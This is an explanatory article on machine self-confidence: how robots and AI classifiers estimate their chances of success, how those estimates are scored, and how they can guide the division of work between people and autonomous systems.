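# Machine self-confidence as a guide to dividing work between people and autonomous systems

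## What machine self-confidence is and why people might need it

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous system's estimate of how well it will carry out an assigned task, given what it knows of the world, itself and its reasoning. Roboticists took up the idea in the 2010s to help human supervisors decide how much of a job to leave to a robot. Researchers also study such estimates in image classifiers and language models, where the estimate is usually only the probability that a single answer is right.

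*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a search-and-rescue team that is looking for survivors after a disaster and sends a ground robot into an area too dangerous for people. A supervisor at a safe distance receives telemetry and video, and must either let the robot drive itself or take the controls. The supervisor can see rubble in the video but cannot tell from it whether the robot's planner can handle that kind of rubble, or whether its map still matches the ground after the last fall of debris. If the supervisor leaves the robot in charge where it drives badly, the team may lose the robot and fail the mission. If the supervisor drives where the robot would have managed, the attention spent on steering is wasted. After an unexpected failure, people also trust a robot less, and may stop relying on it even for work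 it does well.

Roboticists call the share of a task that a machine does without a person its level of autonomy. The level ranges from full manual control to full autonomy. On many robots it can change during a task, and depending on the robot, the supervisor, the robot or both can initiate the change. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes an online experiment in which participants guided a simulated robot through a grid world, switching between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. Craters ended the task in either mode. For robots on real rough ground, *Tele-Traversability* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the robot navigates and the operator sets policies and steps in for exceptional cases. This requires a person or a machine to recognise those cases. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision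 and Intervention* (2026) compares how operators with different levels of experience step in, and reports a need for both interventions started by the person and help requests started by the robot.

### Why people misjudge machines

People often judge what work others can handle on thin evidence, and they mostly get it right. Someone who watches a new colleague reverse a van into a tight bay will assume that the colleague can also drive in the rain and will stop at a flooded road. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls this generalising "from a performance to a competence", and argues that the models people use for it do not apply to AI systems. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) starts from Brooks's remark. It adds that autonomous systems succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways, so an observer's instincts mislead, and that these systems generally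 lack the ability, which people expect of a colleague, to recognise and admit that a job is beyond them.

The running example is a driverless doughnut truck that must cross a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. Ground sensors give the truck uncertain information about where the gang is. A dispatcher can approve or cancel the run but has no detailed knowledge of the planning software. Carrying bread or medical supplies instead of doughnuts makes no important difference to the truck's task. But the truck may do much worse if it must also save fuel or avoid potholes and its designers never allowed for those constraints. Unusual weather that upsets the sensors could also worsen its performance. A dispatcher who has only watched good runs cannot tell which of these changes are harmless.

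Israelsen and colleagues explain that every such system rests on design assumptions. When the assumptions hold, the system will probably perform as its designers intended, but when one fails, the chance of success often drops sharply. They doubt that a machine can, in general, check its assumptions one by one, because a sophisticated system has a huge number of them and nobody can say in advance which will matter. A system may also succeed even when an assumption fails, which is a good argument for estimating its chance of success in degrees. They also point out that most research on explaining machine decisions assumes the machine is capable of the task, and so doesn't address whether anyone should have given it the task.

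A system's competency boundary is the limit of the conditions in which it performs to the standard its user has set. The definition includes the standard because a truck that is competent for a two-hour delivery may not be competent for a one-hour delivery on the same roads. A full statement of the boundary can be very specific, and few users ever receive one. Israelsen and colleagues imagine a truck that can safely avoid the gang over 80 kilometres, with 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, with its sensors between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius.

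### The 2015 symposium

The definition of machine self-confidence given above follows one in a symposium call for papers from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2015) described self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to carry out assigned tasks despite uncertainty in its knowledge of the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. The rescue robot's map might not show a collapsed corridor, for example, or a slipping wheel might throw off its estimate of its own position. Its planner might also run out of computing time before comparing enough routes, or its motors might not quite deliver the turn the planner specified.

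AAAI insisted that self-confidence goes beyond the probability of success that a system calculates from its model. In the rescue case, a planner may correctly calculate from its map a 90% chance of reaching the far side of a building, but the map may have become inaccurate an hour ago. Self-confidence is supposed to include doubt about the map as well. Much of what engineers have since built covers only part of this demanding definition.

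The call included questions about what self-confidence means for a machine, which factors influence it, and how to compute and communicate it. Under the theme of competence, it included the question of how a system can determine that a situation is outside its competency boundary, or is about to be. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) later connected self-confidence and competence through a scale whose lowest value means that some aspect of the task is completely outside the boundary. An earlier scheme required experts to assign a value in advance to every scenario the machine might face, but the 2022 framework derives its values from information the machine already has from setting up and solving the task.

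The eight papers in AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* covered robots that pick parts out of bins, adaptive flight control, language understanding and military systems. One proposed a way to approximate the "surprise index", which measures how improbable an observation is under a model. Conlon and colleagues later used the index to detect when a robot's predictions no longer matched its surroundings.

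According to *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016), participants agreed that self-confidence could serve as a shortcut to trust and coordination. They also asked, without settling the question, whether a machine should always report it honestly. A designer who knows that operators take over at the first sign of doubt might inflate a middling estimate and get a better result on that occasion. But the estimate is useful only because it tracks the machine's actual chances of success, and an operator who discovers the inflation has reason to discount every later report, including the accurate ones. The participants also wondered whether autonomous machines might one day need licences, with knowledge exams and skills tests like those for pilots. The report distinguishes automation, which relegates a task to a machine, from autonomy, which delegates it.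 A person who delegates is still responsible for the choice of delegate, and so can use information about what the delegate can do.

### Dividing work by fixed strengths

Engineers divided work between people and machines long before machines could estimate anything about themselves. The best-known rule is to give each task to whichever does it better. It is usually traced to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to Fitts's list in that report, people are better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly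 and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

The list later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. Its compilers were right to warn that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, since software now routinely perceives patterns. The bigger problem here is that the list divides work by kind of task. The rescue supervisor already knows that the task is driving, but needs to know whether the robot or the person will drive better through this doorway, with this much dust in the air, and the answer may change at the next doorway. Recent work on robots has moved in the same direction. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, treats the allocation of functions as something that should change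 as tasks and environments do.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to the whole method of listing who does what. They argue that such a list treats automation as a substitution, as if a machine could take over one function and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In practice automation changes the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can work well together. Defenders of the list reply, with some justification, that an engineer cannot use this advice to decide whether to automate a given function.

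Automation changes the operator's job in a way that matters for the rescue supervisor. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them, and discussed the classic arrangement in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Three decades earlier, Fitts and colleagues had warned that people who watch a machine that seldom needs them grow bored and inattentive, and that they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following events for some time. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may also become less skilled at flying by hand. Fitts and colleagues concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

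A confidence signal could help with this problem by flagging when the machine is likely to fail, so the person need not constantly watch a video feed. But Dekker and Woods's objection also applies to the signal. A supervisor with a confidence display has a new job that includes interpreting the display, and may look at the video less than before.

### Trust that matches capability

Whether a supervisor leaves the robot in charge depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's advice or leaving it in charge. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it, for instance because they have no time to engage it.

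Lee and See describe two kinds of failure, which human-factors researchers call misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. The aim is therefore trust that matches what the machine can do, and Lee and See distinguish three aspects of that match. Trust is well calibrated when its level corresponds to the machine's capability. It has good resolution when a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. It is specific when it attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the machine as a whole. A supervisor who trusts the rescue robot "about 70%" everywhere may be right on average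 but not know when to take the controls.

Relying on a machine is appropriate when it is a better choice than a person for the task at hand, so matching trust to the machine's capability is not quite enough to decide whom to rely on. Suppose the robot gets through heavy rubble six times in ten. That is poor, but a person steering over a delayed video link might succeed only four times in ten. The robot's confidence, even if accurate, would not show that the robot is the better choice, because it describes only the robot's chances.

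### Calibration and discrimination

A machine's confidence can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. A calibrated system is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the exact numbers. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

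In the invented example below, two systems give the same answers to ten cases and differ only in their confidence. A person has also tried the ten cases.

| Case | Both systems' answer | Person's answer | System A's confidence | System B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | right | right | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | right | right | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | right | right | 70% | 99% |
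| 5 | right | wrong | 70% | 99% |
| 6 | right | wrong | 70% | 99% |
| 7 | right | wrong | 70% | 99% |
| 8 | wrong | right | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | right | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 70% | 90% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each of its ten answers 70% confidence and seven are right. But its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to hand over, because it is the same for every case (an AUROC of 0.5). A supervisor who wants to pass three cases to the person might as well pick them at random, and would get 6.7 right answers on average, slightly fewer than the seven the machine gets alone.

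System B is badly calibrated, since it gives three answers 90% confidence and gets all three wrong. But its confidence is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. The machine alone gets seven answers right, and the person alone gets six. If the machine passes its three lowest-confidence cases to the person, who gets two of them right, the total rises to nine. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either alone.

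Calibration still matters. A supervisor who takes System B's 90% at face value will leave all three bad answers alone. But anyone with a record of past results can learn that 90% from this system is a warning and relabel its figures accordingly. Relabelling cannot help System A, because its figures are all the same.

The joint score depends just as much on which cases the person gets right. Suppose the person's six right answers had fallen on cases 1 to 6. System B's confidence would still identify the machine's errors perfectly, but handing those three cases to the person would gain nothing, because the person gets them wrong too. To raise the joint score, the confidence signal has to identify cases where the machine fails and the person would succeed, and an AUROC computed from the machine's answers alone cannot show whether it does.

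A machine's estimate improves the joint result only if several steps go well. The machine must produce an estimate that varies with its real chances of success. The person must interpret it sensibly, and may learn over many cases where the machine is weak. Then the person, the machine or a rule must divide the work accordingly, and whoever receives a case must do it well. A failure at any step can make the others useless. For example, a supervisor who sees System B's figures but never acts on them still gets seven out of ten.

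## How a robot estimates its own chances before and during a task

The simplest way to give a robot a confidence figure is to have an expert supply one. Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes did this in 2015, in work that Israelsen and colleagues credit with introducing the term "machine self-confidence". Designers coded confidence values into the system by hand. A graphical display showed supervisors these values during the task to alert them to gaps in the machine's perception or decision-making.

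Rating situations in advance is hard because there are so many of them. Suppose ten conditions matter to a rescue robot, such as dust, slope and battery charge, and each can be good, middling or bad. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Experts would first have to identify the ten conditions, then either rate every combination or decide which ones to group together.

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder replaced the experts' ratings with calculations. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, splits confidence into five factors, each assessing a different part of how a robot turns an instruction into action. People still decide what to measure and what counts as good enough.

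### How a planning robot represents its task

Most of this work concerns robots that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. It has four parts. The states are the possible situations. For the doughnut truck, a state is the truck's position together with the motorcycle gang's. The actions are the moves available at each step, such as turning left or staying put. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The reward function adds or subtracts points. In one version, Israelsen and colleagues give the truck 1,000 points for reaching its destination, take away 1,000 if the gang catches it, and take away 100 for each time step when neither happens. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action,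 not on how the truck got there.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A solver is a program that looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually weighting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. An exact solver must work through every combination of state and action, which takes too long on a large road network, so robots often use approximate solvers. A popular one is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current state, to a limited depth, and picks the move that turned out best.

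### The five factors

Each part of this process can go wrong on its own. The table gives the question behind each factor and a weakness it might reveal in the truck.

| Factor | Question | Possible weakness in the truck | Method available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task? | The dispatcher wants undamaged doughnuts, but the rewards only count time and capture | Ideas only |
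| Model validity | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | The gang moves faster than the model assumes | Yes, for some robots |
| Solver quality | Is the plan good, given the model? | The solver looks too few moves ahead for a large network | Yes |
| Outcome assessment | Will the plan lead to acceptable results? | There is only one road to the destination and the gang is near it | Yes |
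| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | The gang ambushes vehicles at a junction, which the model leaves out | Ideas only |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out outcome assessment and solver quality in detail, and Conlon and colleagues later added a measure of model validity for ground robots. User intent is harder to assess because a test would have to detect that the states and rewards leave out something the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can do this. The measure of past experience is also unfinished, which is unfortunate because it draws on real runs and so could expose weaknesses that the designers never thought of.

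The factors depend on one another. The quality of an outcome assessment depends on the plan it simulates, and both the plan and the simulation depend on the model. A high score on one factor can therefore be useless if another is low. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a robot could report all five values, or only the lowest.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

Outcome assessment is the factor closest to what a supervisor usually wants to know, which is whether the result will be good enough. The expected reward that the solver already has for its plan is a poor measure of this. It is an average, so it can be the same for a plan that always does moderately well and one that sometimes succeeds fully and sometimes fails badly. Its units are also arbitrary, since doubling every reward would double the figure without changing what the robot does.

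The robot simulates the task many times under its plan and records a result that matters to the user, such as the finishing time. The user sets a standard for that result. In an invented example, the standard is a limit of 60 seconds, and the simulations predict three possible times. The robot multiplies each time's margin above or below the limit by the probability of that time.

| Predicted time | Probability | Margin | Probability × margin |
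|---|---|---|---|
| 45 s | 0.5 | 15 s early | 7.5 |
| 55 s | 0.3 | 5 s early | 1.5 |
| 75 s | 0.2 | 15 s late | 3.0 |

The good side adds up to 9 and the bad side to 3. Statisticians call these sums the upper partial moment (U) and the lower partial moment (L). Investment analysts use their ratio, which is 3 here, to weigh gains against losses. The ratio can grow without limit, so the last step converts it to a score on a fixed scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score is (U − L)/(U + L), which gives 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is U/(U + L), which gives 0.75.

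The sources give different formulas for this last step. Israelsen and colleagues apply an S-shaped logistic function to the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the simple fractions above. Conlon and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, as 1/(1 + e^(−U/L)), almost certainly by mistake. Since U/L is never negative, the printed formula can never give less than 0.5, and a ratio of 3 would give 0.95. Yet the same article reports scores near zero for a blocked robot. It also describes the function's input as ranging from negative to positive infinity, which is true of the logarithm but not of the ratio.

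The robot can then translate the score into a phrase. Conlon and colleagues label scores below 0.25 "very bad confidence" and scores of 0.75 or more "very good confidence", with "bad", "fair" and "good" in between. The score in the example is on the border between "good" and "very good".

The score can differ widely from the probability of meeting the limit, although the two are easy to confuse. In the example, the score is 0.75 but the robot meets the limit 80% of the time. Suppose another robot finishes in 24 seconds with probability 0.25 and in 64 seconds with probability 0.75. The good side is 36 × 0.25 = 9 and the bad side is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the score is again 0.75, although this robot misses the limit three times in four. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score can mean likely small gains with a slight risk of a large loss, or the reverse.

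This measure may suit a supervisor who would accept frequent small delays in exchange for an occasional very fast run, but it is the wrong one for a hard deadline. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the size of the margins and divides the probability of success by the probability of failure. On the scale from 0 to 1, this version equals the probability of success, which is 0.8 for the first robot and 0.25 for the second.

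Another extension, generalized outcome assessment, lets the user ask about several results separately, such as time, battery charge and the number of places visited. It also adds one to the margin of every result that meets or beats the standard, so that exactly meeting it earns a little credit.

In the truck example, a score can be low even when the plan is the best possible. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries on a typical road network with an optimal policy. The results fell into two clusters, arrivals and captures, and captures were slightly more common, so the score was negative. The researchers also compared three networks. The score was −1 where the gang was certain to catch the truck, higher where a few routes were open, and highest where there were several ways to escape.

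### Telling a hard task from a bad plan

A low outcome score can mean that the task is too hard for that truck under any plan, or that the solver has come up with a poor plan. Israelsen and colleagues showed how the two can be confused by testing an unfinished policy from the solver on the easiest of their three networks. Every simulated run ended with a negative total, and the outcome score was −1. The score was a correct forecast for that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might conclude that no plan would work on that route.

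The difference matters for dividing work because a human driver will probably get caught too if the roads leave no way past the gang, but might do better if the solver has planned badly. Solver quality therefore comes closest of the factors to showing whether a handover would help, although it compares the solver with another program, not with a person.

Israelsen and colleagues have the robot compare its own plan with the expected performance of a "trusted" solver, which has more time and computing power than the robot has on the road. The best possible policy would be the ideal comparison, but a robot that had it would simply use it. Because the trusted solver is too slow to run for every new task, they ran it in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict its performance on other tasks from their features. On the road, the robot simulates its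 own plan and compares the spread of rewards with the spread predicted for the trusted solver.

The comparison starts from the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Two narrow distributions can be completely separate even if their averages differ by a trivial amount, so the method shrinks the distance when the gap between the averages is small compared with the whole range of rewards. It then adds a sign to show which solver is better, and maps the result to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the robot's solver is as good as the trusted one. (Anyone who wants to implement this should check the sign: the printed formula subtracts the robot's average from the trusted solver's, which would give better solvers lower scores, whereas the published results run the other way.)

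In one experiment, solvers that searched six to ten moves ahead performed about equally well on a network of 13 junctions, and solvers that searched three moves or fewer performed much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver searched 25 moves ahead, and only the solvers that searched 22 and 28 moves ahead matched it. A solver that was adequate on the small network was very poor on the large one, and a dispatcher could not have guessed this from watching successful runs in a small town.

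Unexpectedly, on the large map, a solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the mid-range solvers detected just enough danger to delay moving, and lost points as a result.

### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

Estimates made before a task go out of date. For example, falling debris can block a corridor a minute after the robot has reported good confidence. The robot could repeat the assessment as it drives, but simulation is slow. In tests by Conlon and colleagues, each outcome assessment used ten runs of a detailed simulator and took 46 seconds on average. They therefore looked for a quick way to tell when a new assessment was worth the time.

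A robot can check its model with the surprise index, which adds up the model's predicted probabilities for all the observations less likely than the one the robot actually made. An index of 1 means no surprise and 0 means extreme surprise, the reverse of what the name suggests. Suppose the model predicts the robot's position along a corridor as a normal distribution with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is about 0.62 if the robot finds itself at 5.5 metres and about 0.05 at 7 metres. The robot computes the index for each of its position coordinates and takes the lowest value as its measure of model validity.

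The event-triggered algorithm combines this check with outcome assessment. Before setting out, the robot simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores its predicted position for each moment. While driving, it compares its real position with the stored prediction once a second, which takes about three milliseconds. If the index falls below a threshold chosen by the designer, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, reports the new score and replaces the stored predictions.

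Conlon and colleagues first tested whether the index responds to surprises. A simulated robot crossed a rough patch that halved its speed and made its movements erratic. In some runs its model included the patch, in others it did not, and in a third set an unexpected wall blocked the way. They then repeated the tests with a real wheeled robot, using sandbags for the rough patch and a cardboard box for the wall. Each condition had 20 runs.

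| Condition | Average index, simulation | Average index, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough patch, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough patch, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ground was equally rough in the first two rows, so the index was responding to the gap between model and world rather than to difficulty itself. The gap was much smaller on the real robot, however, so a designer who chose a threshold from the simulations alone might have failed to detect the sandbags.

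Conlon and colleagues then tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1 in simulation, where 0 never triggers a new assessment and 1 triggers one almost constantly. As the threshold rose, the error of the reported confidence fell (a correlation of −0.75) and the share of time spent on assessment grew (0.86). Error here means the difference from the score the robot would have computed by reassessing at every step with the same simulator. The tests therefore show how closely occasional reassessment matches constant reassessment, but not whether either score correctly predicted if the robot would arrive in time.

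The team also ran ten live demonstrations, with the article's first author as the supervisor. Someone put a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, and as the gap between its actual and predicted positions grew, the algorithm ran a new assessment and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot around the box and handed back control. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and drove on to its goal. The demonstrations showed that the parts work together, but with a supervisor who knew exactly what the reports meant.

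The robot also relied on printed tags on the box, which its camera could recognise, to add the box to its simulator before reassessing. The robot learns from surprise only that something in its model is wrong. If it cannot work out what, it will repeat the same faulty simulation from a new position and may well get another high score. Conlon and colleagues mention the subtler difficulty that a sensor may measure an obstacle's size correctly without revealing whether it is a cardboard box or a block of concrete.

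### An aircraft that cannot stop to think

A ground robot can stop for 46 seconds to simulate the rest of its task, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied outcome assessment to a small simulated surveillance aircraft that had to visit as many of six targets as it could in 60 seconds. The aircraft planned its flight with a neural network trained to predict what it would do next, using 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements.

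The team simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. In calm air the aircraft almost always visited three targets and finished with an average of 52% of its battery left. In the wind it visited an average of 2.5 targets, ranging from none to four, and finished with an average of 27% of its battery left. The average time to the first target hardly changed (17 seconds in calm air and 16 in wind), but the spread of times doubled.

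The confidence reports reflected these differences. For finishing with at least 40% of the aircraft's battery, the system reported "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" in wind. For visiting three or more targets, it reported "very good" confidence in calm air and about an even chance in wind. For four or more, it reported "very bad" confidence in both conditions. An operator who knows only that the aircraft "can handle" a light wind would learn from these reports which parts of the mission are at risk.

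Conlon and colleagues did not compare the scores with a separate set of flights, so the study shows that the method can summarise a simulation sensibly, but not whether its forecasts would hold for a real aircraft. The method is also slow. Simulating the 25 missions took 47 seconds on average, nearly as long as the mission itself.

### Learning from broken assumptions

A robot can also estimate its chances from its own record. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues begin by listing the assumptions behind the robot's programs. One of their simulated robots had to find its way to a charger. Its mapping program assumed that the camera image was up to date and that nothing else in view had the colour of the robot or the charger, and its steering program assumed that the robot would go straight when told to. For most assumptions,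 the designers wrote a small program, called an alignment checker, that tests during the task whether the assumption holds.

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the assumptions that matter. Cao and colleagues accept that some will be missed, so they add progress checkers, which measure things like the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. If the robot is making poor progress, something is probably wrong, even if no alignment checker has detected a problem. In a second simulated task, Cao and colleagues also used checkers on the robot's own forecasts. One tested whether the estimated completion time kept falling, and another tested whether the estimated chance of success was above one half.

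The robot then looks for moments in past runs when the checkers gave similar readings, and sees how much longer than planned those runs took. The forecast is

total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × multiplier,

where the multiplier comes from the past runs. Suppose 40 seconds have gone by, the planner says that 60 remain, and the limit is 150. The three most similar past runs have multipliers of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 according to how similar they are. They predict totals of 130, 148 and 190 seconds. Two of the three are within the limit, and their weights add up to 0.8, so the estimated chance of success is 80%. A planner that is always too optimistic does little harm here, because the multipliers correct for it.

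Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger task, on a robot moving through a grid of cells, and on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. In the charger task, they distorted the camera image and made the wheels slow or uneven. The rate at which the checkers detected violations correlated with the time the robot took, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The team trained the predictor on two of the mazes and tested it on the other two. For the arm, they used 30 runs for training and 30 for testing. They report that the forecasts separated successful from failed runs in all three tasks. These tests provide better evidence than the event-triggered tests because they compare forecasts with what the robots then did.

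The method needs a varied record that includes failures, which are difficult to collect with a real robot. Someone must also write the checkers, and some are hard to write. For the robot arm, the team had no checker for whether the camera was properly calibrated.

### Confident errors

Any confidence estimate based on simulation can mislead when the robot's model is wrong, because the simulation usually uses the same model as the plan. If the rescue robot's map shows an open corridor where the ceiling has collapsed, the planner will send the robot through it, and every simulated run will succeed. Running ten thousand simulations instead of ten makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the map. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overestimate how good they are at it. Their framework has some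 protection, because the user's standard comes from outside the robot and a low score for model validity casts doubt on the other scores. They consider this protection limited, since most of the data still come from the robot's own model of the task.

The surprise index helps only after the robot has encountered a discrepancy, and in a damaged building the first unexpected reading may come as the floor gives way. The index also covers only the quantities the designer chose to monitor. If it tracks only position, it will not reflect an overheating motor until the robot slows down. It is also less sensitive when the model's predictions are vague. In the threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum spread of 1 metre on the predicted positions to keep an overconfident model from flagging every small deviation as an anomaly. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, a robot half a metre off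 course still has an index of 0.62, which would not trigger a reassessment at a threshold of 0.5.

Estimating from a record of past runs has a similar weakness. The method of Cao and colleagues always finds the most similar past runs, even when none is close to the present situation. In the charger task, once every past run is far enough from the present readings, the formula gives them all the same small weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The robot would then report an ordinary-looking probability based on runs that have little to do with its situation.

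Someone has to check a robot's confidence against real results. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which, according to Israelsen and colleagues, asked research teams to specify how they would validate such self-assessments. The metrics included coverage (whether the assessment captures everything that affects competence), correctness (whether it gets the effect of each influence right), fidelity (whether it predicts the level of competence accurately) and reliability (whether the system performs at the level it stated). A self-assessment based on a simulation with the wrong map could fail on all four, and only real runs would reveal the failure.

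To measure fidelity, the Colorado researchers and their collaborators used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over many cases. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

The Brier score is a sensible test of probability estimates, but it can mislead anyone who wants to use confidence to divide work. In the invented ten-case example, System A, which gave every answer 70% confidence, has a Brier score of 0.21, and System B has 0.24. Lower scores are better, so System A does better on this test, even though only System B's confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct answers.

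## How well classifiers and language models know when they are wrong

The robots described so far could rehearse a task in a simulator, but an image classifier or a language model usually cannot. Any estimate of whether it is right therefore has to come from its output or from the internal calculations that produced it.

### Ways to get a confidence value

The output probability is the measure of confidence that takes the least computation, because the classifier already calculates it. An image classifier calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the results add up to 1. If the logits for "cat", "fox" and "dog" are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier answers "cat" with 84% confidence.

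A language model calculates probabilities in the same way for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. A longer answer has many token probabilities, which engineers have to combine, for example by averaging. The result mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording, since there may be several ways to phrase a date that the model has learned well. Companies also often withhold the probabilities, which is why Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested only models with published weights in *Last Step Matters*.

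A user can also ask for a percentage along with the answer, which takes a few extra tokens and works with any language model. In a variant called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the user gives the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". Findings differ on whether stated percentages are better than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers the partial explanation that the better method can depend on how researchers compare the two, even when the answers are the same.

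To measure agreement, the user asks the model the same question several times, for example ten, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. The method suits short answers, but in free text "1932" and "It opened in 1932" would count as different answers even though they agree.

Semantic entropy, introduced in 2023, solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A second model checks pairs of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups. Suppose seven of ten answers give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, two give 1930 and one gives 1935. The entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. Dividing by log 10, the maximum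 for ten answers, gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). This takes ten answers and up to 90 checks, one in each direction for 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

Probes do not require a model to answer the same question repeatedly. A probe is a small formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally while processing a question. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score. Training a probe to predict accuracy requires questions on which the model's answers have already been marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation per question, but only someone with access to the model's activations can use it. *Semantic Entropy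 Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single internal state. On the model Llama-2-7B, these probes detected fabricated answers better than probes trained on accuracy, but less well than methods that needed ten times as much computation.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Raw confidence values are often too high, and engineers can correct them with held-out cases, which have known answers and which the model did not train on. They usually measure how far confidence is from accuracy with expected calibration error. They group the cases into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. In the invented ten-case example, System B gave seven right answers 99% confidence and three wrong ones 90%. Its gaps are 1 and 90 percentage points,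 so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the correct answers in held-out data most probable. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. The model still chooses the same answer, because the scaling doesn't change which logit is largest.

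A model's confidence can be made more accurate with few labelled examples when the correction is a single number. In a company blog post, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that sorted customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Rescaling its confidence with a temperature, a single number fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the calibration error by a third.

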